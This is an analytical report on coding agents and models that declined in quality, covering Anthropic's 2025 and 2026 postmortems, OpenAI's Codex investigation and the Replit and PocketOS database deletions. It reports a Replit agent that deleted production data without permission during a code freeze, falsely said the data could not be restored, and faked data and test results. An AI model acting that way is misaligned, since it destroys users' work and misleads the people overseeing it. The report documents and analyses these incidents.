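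A mismatch in numerical precision caused the December problem. Claude's models calculate probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. XLA, the compiler that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, may convert some operations to fp32 to save time, under a setting that is on by default. Some steps then ran at one precision and some at the other, so they could differ on which token was most probable.

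An invented example, simpler than the real code, shows how a token can get lost this way. The most likely token has a probability of 0.3012. One step works in fp32 and sets the cut-off at the highest probability, 0.3012. The next step works in bf16, where the same probability rounds to 0.3008. That is below the cut-off, so the code discards the token.

By August 2025, engineers had traced the December problem to this compiler setting. They rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision issues and removed the workaround because they believed they had addressed the root cause. The postmortem dates the deployment to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another; the incident log gives 26 August.

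The workaround had been hiding another problem, a compiler bug that affected an operation called approximate top-k. The code used this operation, which accepts small inaccuracies to save time, to find the most probable tokens. The inaccuracies should affect only tokens near the bottom of the list, where they do little harm. But the bug sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results and lose the most probable token. This happened only with certain model configurations and certain batch sizes, a batch being the set of requests that a server processes together. In a busy service, batch size usually depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, so their requests could be part of the reason for a bad word in one person's answer.

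The fault was hard to isolate even with access to the code. It changed with unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before or after it, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers isolated a piece of code that gave correct results on CPUs and wrong ones on TPUs, and sent it to the Google engineers who had developed the algorithm. During the investigation, Anthropic also found that the exact version of top-k was no longer as slow as it had once been, so it switched to that version and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

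### One dropped token, in numbers

Here is the effect on a single word, again with invented figures. Claude is writing a short function that has stored its answer in the variable "total". It has just written "return", and four tokens could come next.

| Next token (invented) | Normal probability | Probability after the fault removes the first |
|---|---|---|
| total | 0.62 | – |
| result | 0.21 | 0.55 |
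| value | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| None | 0.06 | 0.16 |

A top-p threshold of 0.99 would normally keep all four tokens, since the probabilities of the first three add up to only 0.94. Without "total", the other three add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the right-hand column. The chance of choosing "total", the correct word, falls from 62% to zero. At a temperature of zero, the output would always be "result" instead of "total".

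Claude then reads "return result" as part of its own answer. It may well notice that the function contains nothing called "result" and correct the line, but it cannot read the probabilities that had ranked "total" above "result".

Even if Claude were given the whole table and told that such a fault existed, it could not say much about this one word. "Result" would appear 21% of the time in a healthy system and 55% of the time when a token had been dropped, so its appearance multiplies the odds of a dropped token by about 2.6. If the fault struck one token in a thousand, the probability that it explained this word would rise from 0.1% to about 0.26%, and ordinary chance would remain by far the better explanation. Detecting the fault requires many such words or a rerun on another machine.

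### What Claude said about itself

Neither Anthropic's postmortem nor the press coverage of it quotes Claude on its own degradation. Nobody appears to have published an exchange from those weeks in which a user asked Claude whether Anthropic had throttled or compressed it. The closest evidence comes from the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude alongside other models, where users reported asking the model to identify itself. Their posts are anecdotes from people who were already dissatisfied, and they rest largely on screenshots.

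In *MAX Opus 4.1 is using Sonnet 3.5 under the hood?*, the user Mwftw described paying 19 cents for an "extremely poor" answer from Opus 4.1. Mwftw had instructed the model to state its name and version with every request, and at the end of this answer it identified itself as Sonnet 3.5. Someone in the forum denied any misrouting, explaining that Anthropic trains its models only with the name "Claude", that the training data for Opus 4.1 contained information about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the model got its own version wrong about 30% of the time in tests. The post is undated, so it is unclear whether the answer came during the days when Opus 4.1 was producing corrupted output. Even if the answer was as bad as the user thought, the model's statement about its version would be poor evidence of the reason.

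A fuller transcript dates from July 2025, before the first of Anthropic's three faults. In *Model Discrepancy*, the user qurore selected Sonnet 4 and asked the model what it was. It answered that it was Sonnet 4, and its reasoning text cited the system prompt, which contained that name. The user then asked it to ignore the system prompt and give its "true model's name". Claude answered that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that the system prompt was "not accurate", because as far as it knew there was no Claude Sonnet 4. The user thanked it for its honesty and asked where the false name came from, and Claude correctly pointed to the opening line of the system prompt.

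Claude could look up that last answer, but it had nothing to support its answer about its "true" name, and the question had already implied that the system prompt was false. qurore took the exchange as evidence that Cursor was secretly serving the older model. Another forum member objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no thinking mode, while some of these answers came with reasoning text. A third user switched between models in several new chats and found that Sonnet 4 named itself correctly in some and called itself 3.5 in others. This is consistent with a model that doesn't know its version, but also with occasional switching behind the scenes.

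Some users moved on to asking about recent events that only the newer model's training data should cover. qurore compared the answers in Cursor with those on Claude's website and considered the misrouting proven, but the two products have different system prompts, which could also change the answers. Testing a model's knowledge is still sounder than asking which model it is, because the result does not depend on the model's description of itself.

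Asking Claude which model it was would not have revealed the August misrouting, because Anthropic said it had sent Sonnet 4 requests to servers with a different configuration, not to an older model. If Claude had called itself 3.5 Sonnet on one of those servers, a user who suspected a switch to an older model might have felt vindicated, but would still have been wrong.

### What an answer about degradation could have rested on

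If a user asked Claude in August 2025 whether it had got worse, Claude had very little evidence to draw on. It had no record of its earlier performance. Its training data may have included the older disputes that The Decoder recalls, over GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in August 2024. From these it could have produced a plausible reply about throttling, or an equally plausible one about users' rising expectations.

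In the system prompt it published for Opus 4.1, Anthropic instructed Claude to respond normally to people who seemed unhappy with its performance, then tell them that it could not learn from the current conversation but that they could press the thumbs-down button. This advice was better than a diagnosis would have been, because Anthropic's engineers had least access to conversations that nobody had reported as feedback, and pressing the button is one way to report them.

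A version of Claude with web search could have done more, but what it could find depended on the date. In mid-August it would have found complaints and theories. At the end of the month it would have found a notice about Opus that presented the problem as solved, and from 9 September a mention of bugs in two other models, with hardly any detail. The dropped token and the misrouted requests did not become public until 17 September, so a confident answer before then could have been right only by luck.

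When users complained of another decline in spring 2026, an analyst did ask Claude about it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes Claude's confident reply. The causes that time were in the software around the model.

### What Anthropic missed for weeks

Anthropic had the logs, the code and the ability to rerun requests, but still needed about six weeks from the first fault to the full explanation. Users began to complain in early August. Their reports at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and engineers did not open an investigation until late in the month.

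Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline. One reason it gave is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. Another reason is noise. On a coding test of 500 tasks where Claude normally passes 70%, for example, chance alone would typically move the score by about 2 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests went to a wrong server and all of them failed, the score would drop by less than 0.6 points, too little to notice. Anthropic committed to running quality tests continuously on its production systems, where they could catch errors like the load-balancing one.

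The company's privacy controls also kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. The reports they received seemed to contradict one another because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing, which had seemed routine.

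Anthropic remained uncertain about which models the compiler fault had affected. Engineers confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. They later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were compatible with the same fault, and reversed the change there too. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but removed the change as a precaution. The incident log had listed Opus 3 as affected without qualification, whereas Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that it believed the fault "could have" affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic therefore cannot say whether the fault contributed to an odd answer that a Sonnet 4 user received at the end of August.

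Mike Hearn, in a Hacker News comment quoted by InfoQ, questioned whether the remedies were adequate. He was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code gives the right result. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its output, and the planned improvements relied mainly on more evaluations of the model.

### Doubts about the denial

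Anthropic wrote near the top of the postmortem, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It had published a similar sentence on 9 September, and Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, read it as a direct answer to the accusations against the company.

Many users did not believe Anthropic. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025) was sure that the company had degraded Claude "100% on purpose", because Claude Code had become so popular that Anthropic was short of capacity or losing money. Another asked how Anthropic's promise to leave the models alone fitted with its statement, in the August notice, that it often makes changes to improve efficiency and throughput. Willison replied that the promise concerned the weights, and that faster serving was compatible with it as long as output quality stayed the same, which on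 this occasion it clearly had not.

Users who suspected that efficiency had something to do with the decline were largely right. Two of the three faults arose in code meant to make Claude run faster, and a change to load balancing made the third much worse. InfoQ also reported that Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised for a "rough summer" and acknowledged capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. But the evidence does not support the claim that Anthropic accepted worse answers in exchange for efficiency. Its engineers reversed the changes when they found the faults, and gave up some speed to get an exact calculation.

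In the same thread, people who had seen none of Anthropic's records made some good technical guesses. One commenter suspected floating-point arithmetic, where the precision mismatch occurred. The only cause another could think of was requests going to the wrong model, which is close to the misrouting. A third had a detailed theory about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts easy words for a large one, but the postmortem doesn't mention it. All three guesses were reasonable before 17 September. Claude could have produced the same list from general knowledge, but would have had no better way to choose from it.

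Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, welcomed the amount of detail in Anthropic's postmortem but thought the company's reputation for reliable service had taken a "notable hit". In the thread on the postmortem, a customer who used Claude Code through Google's cloud wrote that he had never noticed a decline, which is consistent with the misrouting rate Anthropic gave for that platform, under 0.0004% of requests. Others argued over the 30% figure. The version they quoted referred to Claude Code users in general, and one of them objected that including people who had not used the product at the time would lower the percentage. The wording now on Anthropic's site counts only users who made requests in that period.

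One commenter in that thread accepted that the faults were unintentional but raised a more lasting objection, that Anthropic had not published how many requests the compiler bug affected and customers had no way to find out. Customers can measure downtime or response time and hold a supplier to it, but a decline in the quality of answers is very hard to prove. In July, a user on the Cursor forum had already asked for records that would help, including a verifiable identifier for the model that answered each request and a log entry whenever a request was routed elsewhere. After the September faults, Anthropic promised better tests and debugging tools, but no such records for individual customers.

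## Claude Code in March and April 2026: causes in the software around the model

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. In a postmortem published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the reports to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a post in which Anthropic's developer team wrote, "The models themselves didn't regress." Willison (2026) accepted that the complaints were justified and that the models were not to blame.

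| Change | In effect | Models | What the model could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Its own reasoning, with no longer version to compare |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A shortened history, with little sign of the deletions |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The instruction itself |

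Each change affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic's engineers began looking into reports in early March. At first they could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and they did not reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in their tests. Fortune (2026) reported that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

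### The effort setting

Claude Code's requests to the API include an effort setting, which trades longer reasoning against speed and cost. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. Some users then found that the model reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog.

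Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an effort-level selector, but most people kept the default. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the decision, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

Users who read the dialog knew about a change that could explain weaker answers, and they could undo it. Claude was less able to detect the change, because its reasoning is normally brief on easy tasks too. Even if someone had told Claude its effort level, it would have needed to compare its answer with one produced at high effort on the same task to know how much the setting had weakened it.

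### A session in which the reason disappears

The second change was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume an old session. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a conversation, called a cache, so that they don't have to process everything again for the next request. They discard the copy after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens in the context window returns after an hour and the next message alone uses up a significant part of the user's allowance.

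To send less text, engineers decided to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But a bug made Claude Code clear it again with every request for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning each time.

In an invented session, a user comes back from a long lunch and at 2:30 asks Claude Code to fix file uploads that sometimes fail. Claude reads the upload code, which waits one second between attempts. According to a comment beside that line, the storage server can take five seconds to restart. Claude also reads a settings file, which limits the program to 12 requests a minute. In its reasoning, it calculates that this limit allows one request every five seconds, and it attributes the failures to the limit. It changes the wait to five seconds and reports that uploads should now work.

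At 2:40 the user asks for a log message at each attempt. Claude reasons about where to put it and adds it. At 2:45 the user asks, "Why did you change the wait to five seconds?"

| Text from the session | Can Claude read it at 2:45? |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and Claude's replies | Yes |
| The upload code, with the comment about restarts | Yes |
| The settings file, with the limit of 12 requests a minute | Yes |
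| The reasoning that derived five seconds from that limit | No |
| The command that changed one second to five | Yes |
| The reasoning about the log message | Yes |

Claude can still report correctly that it changed the number. It has two possible reasons to give for the change, and the comment about restarts is right next to the edited line. "The storage server can take up to five seconds to restart" would be a plausible answer, consistent with everything left in the context window, but it played no part in the reasoning Claude wrote at 2:30.

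Claude might instead work out the request limit again and give the original reason. Both answers would look equally well founded to the user, since each cites a real line in a file. But suppose Claude gives the other reason, and the user replies that the new storage server restarts in under a second and asks for the old wait back. Claude makes the change, and the program starts to exceed the request limit again.

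The best answer Claude could give at 2:45 would be that the history shows the edit but not the reason for it, and that two explanations fit. To give that answer, Claude would have to notice that something was missing. This is difficult because Opus 4.6 can decide how long to reason, so an edit made without any reasoning could leave the same gap.

The user would also have trouble checking. By then Claude Code hid the model's reasoning from the screen by default, as Cherny (bcherny) explained on Hacker News. McCanna looked for the reasoning in the files that Claude Code saves on the user's computer and found only an encrypted signature, for which Anthropic holds the key (*The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*).

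If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude Code treated it as a new turn, and the bug removed even the reasoning for the current step. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made some people's usage limits run out faster than expected, because requests with reasoning removed no longer matched the cached copy.

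Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

Nobody appears to have published an exchange from those two weeks in which a user asked Claude Code about its forgetfulness, so the invented session shows only the evidence the model would have had.

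### Reading an instruction and knowing its effect

The third change was to Claude Code's system prompt, which is part of the model's input. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added two limits before its release: 25 words between tool calls, and 100 words for a final response unless the task required more detail. If a user had asked why its answers were so short, Claude could have cited these limits.

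Why its code had got worse was much harder for Claude to explain. It could have argued that the limit left it too little room to explain its plans or, just as plausibly, that the limit applied to messages and not to code, but it would have had no measurement to support either argument. Anthropic's engineers had better evidence than the model did, but they mistakenly thought the new prompt was harmless because they had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline.

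Engineers noticed the 3% drop in one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only after they removed individual lines and tested more broadly. An effect this small would be very hard to detect in a single conversation. If 3% means three percentage points and a model normally passes 70% of its tasks, engineers would need roughly 1,900 independent tasks with the line and another 1,900 without it for the drop to be twice the typical difference due to chance.

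The line may not have been harmful in every prompt, either, because Anthropic wrote that it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". An instruction's effect can also vary between models. In a later summary of how Anthropic develops Claude Code, Willison noted that the company had cut the system prompt by 80% and that lists of prohibitions can make the latest models' results worse. Anthropic now tests every change to the prompt separately on each model.

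An instruction's text can be visible while its effect is unknown, even to the people who wrote it. When a model cites an instruction in its system prompt to explain a failure, a user can check whether the instruction exists, but that doesn't show it caused the failure.

InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user blamed them, along with other instructions and the model's training, for five kinds of mistake, then wrote a script that ran before every edit to counter all five. The results improved, and InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script countered several suspected causes at once, so the improvement can't show how much the length instructions contributed.

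### Claude's report on its own logs

The best source for a detailed account by Claude of its own decline is a public complaint from early April. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD, opened a GitHub issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, she had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse its own session logs. Her collaborator Ben Vanik, posting as benvanik (2026), published a long version of the analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

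Claude had far more evidence here than in an ordinary chat, because it had logs of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. It counted the files it had read per edit, which fell from 6.6 up to 12 February to 2.0 in mid-March. Anyone with the logs could repeat that count. Claude also estimated that its reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February, linked the decline to a setting that hid reasoning from users, and concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load. The evidence for these claims about causes is much weaker.

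Cherny answered that the setting affected only the display. In his comment as bcherny, he suggested that Claude had found no reasoning in the transcripts and might not have realised that it still existed. The warning was fair, but Claude had partly allowed for the problem. Hidden blocks of reasoning still carried a signature, and Claude used the signature's length to estimate the length of the reasoning. Where Claude could see both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971.

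Its own estimates are evidence against hiding the reasoning as a cause. The typical block of reasoning was an estimated 560 characters long in the first days of March, when nearly all reasoning was still visible, and about 600 after 12 March, when none was. If hiding the reasoning had shortened it, the second figure should have been lower.

The claim about load has a similar weakness. Claude compared the typical signature length at different hours of the day. The highest hourly figure was 2.6 times the lowest before Anthropic hid the reasoning, and 8.8 times afterwards. Claude read the wider range as a sign of rationing. But the highest figure came from an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest from one with 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again about 2.6. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't support the theory either. The company wrote that it never intentionally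 degrades its models and that the software running them was unaffected.

The dates also fit the postmortem poorly. In the week of 16 February, Claude was already down to 2.8 reads per edit, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The bug that deleted reasoning began six days before the logs end, and the length limits came two weeks after they end. InfoQ wrote that the symptoms in the analysis "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but only the lower default effort was in place for much of the period the logs cover.

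Cherny had named an earlier change that fits better. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. He returned to this change in a later comment, after reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user. Anthropic's records showed high effort on every request, so the new default was not the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had assigned too little reasoning to some turns, and his team was still investigating. The postmortem does not list this as a cause.

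However, adaptive thinking cannot explain the whole decline in Claude's figures, because reads per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, before the switch. Changes in the team's work may account for part of the decline. According to benvanik, the team went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across many more projects.

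TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* repeated a widely reported figure that violations caught by a "stop hook" rose from zero to about ten a day in March. The hook is a script that blocks Claude from stopping when its message contains phrases such as "good stopping point". The analysis also says that the hook had not been needed before and that each phrase was added after an incident, so the earlier zero may mean only that nobody was counting violations then.

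In logs from those weeks, Claude also wrote "That was lazy and wrong" in one session and said in another that it had "rushed" the work. The analysis calls these admissions unprompted, although each followed a user's correction. They may describe the work accurately, since Claude had often edited files without reading them first. But "lazy" doesn't identify a cause that anyone could find and fix, and Claude did not mention its effort setting or adaptive thinking. The stop hook also gave Claude instructions such as "You own every change", which would have encouraged it to take the blame.

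The analysis ends with a note in Claude's name that includes the sentence "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not." This is consistent with the limits of the evidence described so far, although a model could write such a sentence from general knowledge of how models work. A few lines later, the note includes a request to Anthropic, "Please give me back my ability to think." The request assumes a cause that Claude had just written it could not observe. Vanik seems to have held the same theory, since he joked in his introduction that any errors were Anthropic's fault for not letting Claude think. He did not publish his prompts, so it is unclear how much of the theory came from him.

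### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025. Reports of worse performance had increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) wrote on behalf of the Codex team that they had found no single large problem and believed a combination of changes in behaviour and smaller faults was responsible.

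The team made everyone at OpenAI use the same setup as customers, and changed the feedback command so that they could trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it. They tested each type of hardware and removed some older machines that had slight problems. They also found a bug in the sampling code that could make Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex could have read the foreign text in its answer but not the bug that caused it, as with Claude's stray Thai words in 2025.

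Another cause, compaction in Codex, resembles the deletion of reasoning in Claude Code. When the context window is nearly full, Codex asks the model to summarise the conversation, clears the window, and starts again with the summary as the first message. Any reasoning the summary omits is lost, and after several rounds the model is working from summaries of summaries. Tibo reports that evaluations confirmed that performance declined with each further compaction in a session. The summary was at least recognisable as one in Codex's context, whereas Claude's context did not show that its reasoning had been deleted.

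Some complaints were about behaviour that a transcript would show in full. For example, users found Codex slow, and in a few sessions the team saw that the model had kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits. Codex could have reported those retries correctly from its own history. The team wrote that Codex had helped them with evaluations and data analysis during the investigation, but they did not quote any explanation from Codex of its own decline.

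The possible causes that OpenAI ruled out are just as useful for judging a model's explanation. The team tested two months of changes to Codex's prompts and concluded that none had contributed. They also found two extra newline characters around the section that describes the available tools, and determined that these made no difference. If Codex had blamed a recent change in its instructions, it would have been wrong, even though the same kind of cause later proved real in Claude Code.

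OpenAI's list of faults omitted one that an outside developer, Fitch, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. It shipped on 1 October 2025 and was still present when OpenAI published its findings at the end of that month. A security measure changed the environment variables (the settings a program inherits when it starts) for the commands that Codex ran. Some programs then fell back to a different way of working without giving an error message. Fitch reported the cause to OpenAI on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and says it was fixed the next day. Fitch explains that the decisive clue was a difference between the variables inside those commands and the ones in the user's own shell. Codex could have listed its own variables, but it would have needed the user's list to detect the difference.

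## Replit's deleted database and other agent failures: company statements beside agents' explanations

Users struggled to show that the faults in Claude Code and Codex had made many sessions somewhat worse, but the damage was obvious when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025. Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's explanation, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave the company's explanation on 20 July. The two accounts give different reasons for the deletion.

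### Lemkin's posts

Lemkin was trying "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app in plain language and an agent writes the code. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates his first daily post to 13 July, the fourth day of the project. On 17 July he complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and misreporting a software test.

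The next day he posted that the agent had deleted the production database, which holds an app's live data, during a code freeze, when nobody may change the code. The agent had also told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces.

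The agent's account survives only in the excerpts Lemkin chose to publish. As The Stack noted, he did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Press reports also don't make clear whether the agent first mentioned panic before or after he asked it to confirm the deletion.

### Four claims and the company's answers

| The agent's claim | Masad's statement of 20 July | Result |
|---|---|---|
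| It changed the database without permission during a freeze | The agent deleted production data; users had complained about freezes | Deletion confirmed; written instructions support the rest |
| It "panicked" when the database looked empty | Nothing about a trigger | No counterpart |
| Nobody could restore the data | Replit had backups and a one-click restore | Refuted |
| It destroyed records of 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | No figures | No counterpart |

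Masad wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He did not say explicitly that it had lacked permission, but Lemkin's instructions leave little doubt that it had. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions named replit.md required the agent to show every proposed change and obtain explicit permission first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent could read these instructions, so it could correctly report that it had broken them.

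The agent's confession adds little to this evidence, because Lemkin had supplied its wording. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and repeated the rest of his question almost word for word.

The agent then described the freeze as a "protection freeze" designed to prevent this kind of damage, which made it sound like a technical safeguard. But the freeze consisted of Lemkin's instructions, and no part of the platform would have blocked a command that violated them. SaaStr explains that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

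The agent wrote that it had run the command "npm run db:push" without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". A transcript could confirm that a query returned no records, but not that the agent panicked. The word "panicked" may come from the many excuses for failure in the model's training text, as a reader named edzieba suggested under the Tom's Hardware article, though nobody tested this.

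The order of events is also puzzling. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, either an earlier step had emptied it or the query gave a misleading result. If an earlier step had emptied it, the command the agent confessed to running did not destroy the data. The agent's version is possible, because a script with this name usually changes a database's tables to match their description in the code and can delete data in the process. Replit should be able to tell from its logs which command removed the records, but Masad did not name one.

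The figures for lost records come from the agent's text. SaaStr later gave the same two figures, including the plus sign, so it probably didn't count the records independently. The agent may have read the numbers in earlier query results. Lemkin or Replit could have counted the records once the data was restored, but neither seems to have published a total.

The agent also appears to have exaggerated the scale of the loss. Fortune quotes it as writing that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had been building the app for nine days, and heise online puts his loss at about 100 hours of work on what he called a demo app, though some of the contact data may have been older than the app. When Lemkin asked the agent to rate the damage, it gave it 95 out of 100, although the data was recoverable.

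### How missing documentation could lead to a false "impossible"

Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and that Replit was changing it to force it to search the company's documentation. In his statement, he did not explain how the lack of access led to the false claim about restoring data, but the product's history suggests a likely explanation.

Replit's rollback originally used git, a tool that records versions of code. Git does not normally record what is in a database, so returning to an earlier version of the code would not restore deleted records. In mid-May 2025 Replit launched App History, which saves the state of the database along with the code at each checkpoint. Replit (2025) announced the feature as "time travel" in its changelog of 16 May. Neon, which supplies the databases, explains that it keeps a history of changes to the data, so Replit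 can return a database to its state at any checkpoint.

Lemkin's agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released both models in the same month that Replit announced the new feature, so their training text probably ended before the announcement. Without current documentation in its context window, the agent had only general knowledge of programming tools and perhaps some knowledge of Replit's older design. It could have concluded from either that a rollback restores code but not data, which would have been correct in April.

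This explanation fits the evidence, but Replit did not publish the obvious test of asking the agent the same question with and without the relevant page. The explanation also covers only part of what the agent wrote. The agent claimed that it had "destroyed all database versions" and, according to heise online, that no automatic backups were available. An outdated idea of how rollback works would not account for these claims about one particular project's storage. The published excerpts do not show that the agent had looked for backups, so these details appear to be confabulation.

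Lemkin considered two possibilities, that the agent had fabricated its answer or that it did not know about the recovery options. SaaStr's article goes further and calls the answer deception. Showing deception would require evidence that the agent had the correct information, such as a documentation page in its context window or reasoning text noting that a restore would work. Nobody appears to have published such evidence, and Masad's statement about the documentation supports the explanation that the agent did not know.

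Missing documentation explains the fake data and false test report that Lemkin had complained about on 17 July much less well. If the agent had run the tests, their results would have been in its context window. LatestLY also reports that the agent made up 4,000 users. The published parts of Masad's statement do not mention any of this, though it may be the stronger evidence of misleading behaviour.

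Neon typically keeps a database's history for up to seven days, so a customer who believed the agent's false claim and gave up might have lost the data permanently after a week. Some news outlets also repeated the claim, including Analytics India Magazine, which reported as fact that there was "no way to reverse the operation" and cited the AI's own logs as confirmation.

Restoring the project could also remove the evidence the agent would need to explain the failure later. Replit's quick-start guide listed the conversation with the agent among the things a rollback reverts, and Neon wrote that the agent "resets to what it knew at that point in time". If a user restored a project this way and then asked the agent why it had deleted the data, the agent would have no record of the deletion and would have to rely on the user's description.

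Replit has since changed the feature again. According to its current documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and customers restore a production database through a separate procedure. The agent's statement that rollback does not cover the production database was wrong in July 2025 but would be roughly right today. An agent needs documentation for the version of the product it is running on, because an old page could lead it to claim that rollback does cover the production database.

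### The conditions behind the deletion, and a missing postmortem

In his statement, Masad focused on the platform. Development work could reach production data, users had no planning-only mode, and the agent lacked the right documentation. These problems contributed to different parts of the failure.

The shared database was the most direct contributing cause. In a later announcement, as the aggregator PulseAugur reproduces it, Replit acknowledged that its apps had "used a single database for both development and live customer data". According to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a post by Replit's Joe Thom, Replit used this design because a single database made changes simpler. If the agent had been using a separate development database, the same command would have damaged only test data.

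A planning mode might have prevented the command from running. Lemkin wanted to keep discussing the app during the freeze, but the only agent he could talk to could also make changes. Replit later introduced Plan Mode, in which users can discuss and outline work without changing the code. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, presumably because a user who returns to the normal mode again relies on the agent to follow instructions. The missing documentation probably played no part in the deletion and affected only what Lemkin heard afterwards.

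In the published excerpts, the agent mentions none of these conditions. It did not have Replit's internal records, but it could have guessed from general knowledge that its access to live data was a problem, because separating development from production is standard practice. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article asked why the agent had that access. As far as is known, Lemkin's questions were about what the agent had done and why, and it answered by discussing its own conduct.

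Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and said that Replit would "conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what happened" (quoted by NDTV). Replit does not appear to have published one. The closest thing is a blog post from the same month, which Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* summarises as 589 words on new features. Replit presented these features, which include checkpoints, separate databases and an agent that is better at consulting documentation before it answers, as a way to avoid problems like Lemkin's.

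Masad also gave Fast Company an interview, which was headlined as an account of what had really happened. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, quotes the article's opening, which says the episode was "not a catastrophic software failure" and that Replit was able to recover the data. Fortune had credited Lemkin with recovering it manually. Both accounts could be true if Lemkin used a restore function that Replit provided, but a postmortem would normally settle such a basic fact.

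Replit has explained its failure in less detail than OpenAI explained sycophancy or Anthropic explained Claude's decline. Masad's statement and the company's posts identify weaknesses that plausibly allowed the deletion, and the remedies address those weaknesses. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. But the company has not published a timeline of commands, an explanation of the empty query or an analysis of why the agent ignored repeated instructions. Lemkin's screenshots remain the main source on these questions, though a model's text is poor evidence of why it ignored instructions.

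### PocketOS: guessing and broken rules

The hosting company Railway gave a more detailed account of a similar deletion in April 2026. It hosted the data of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the code editor Cursor with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April the agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds.

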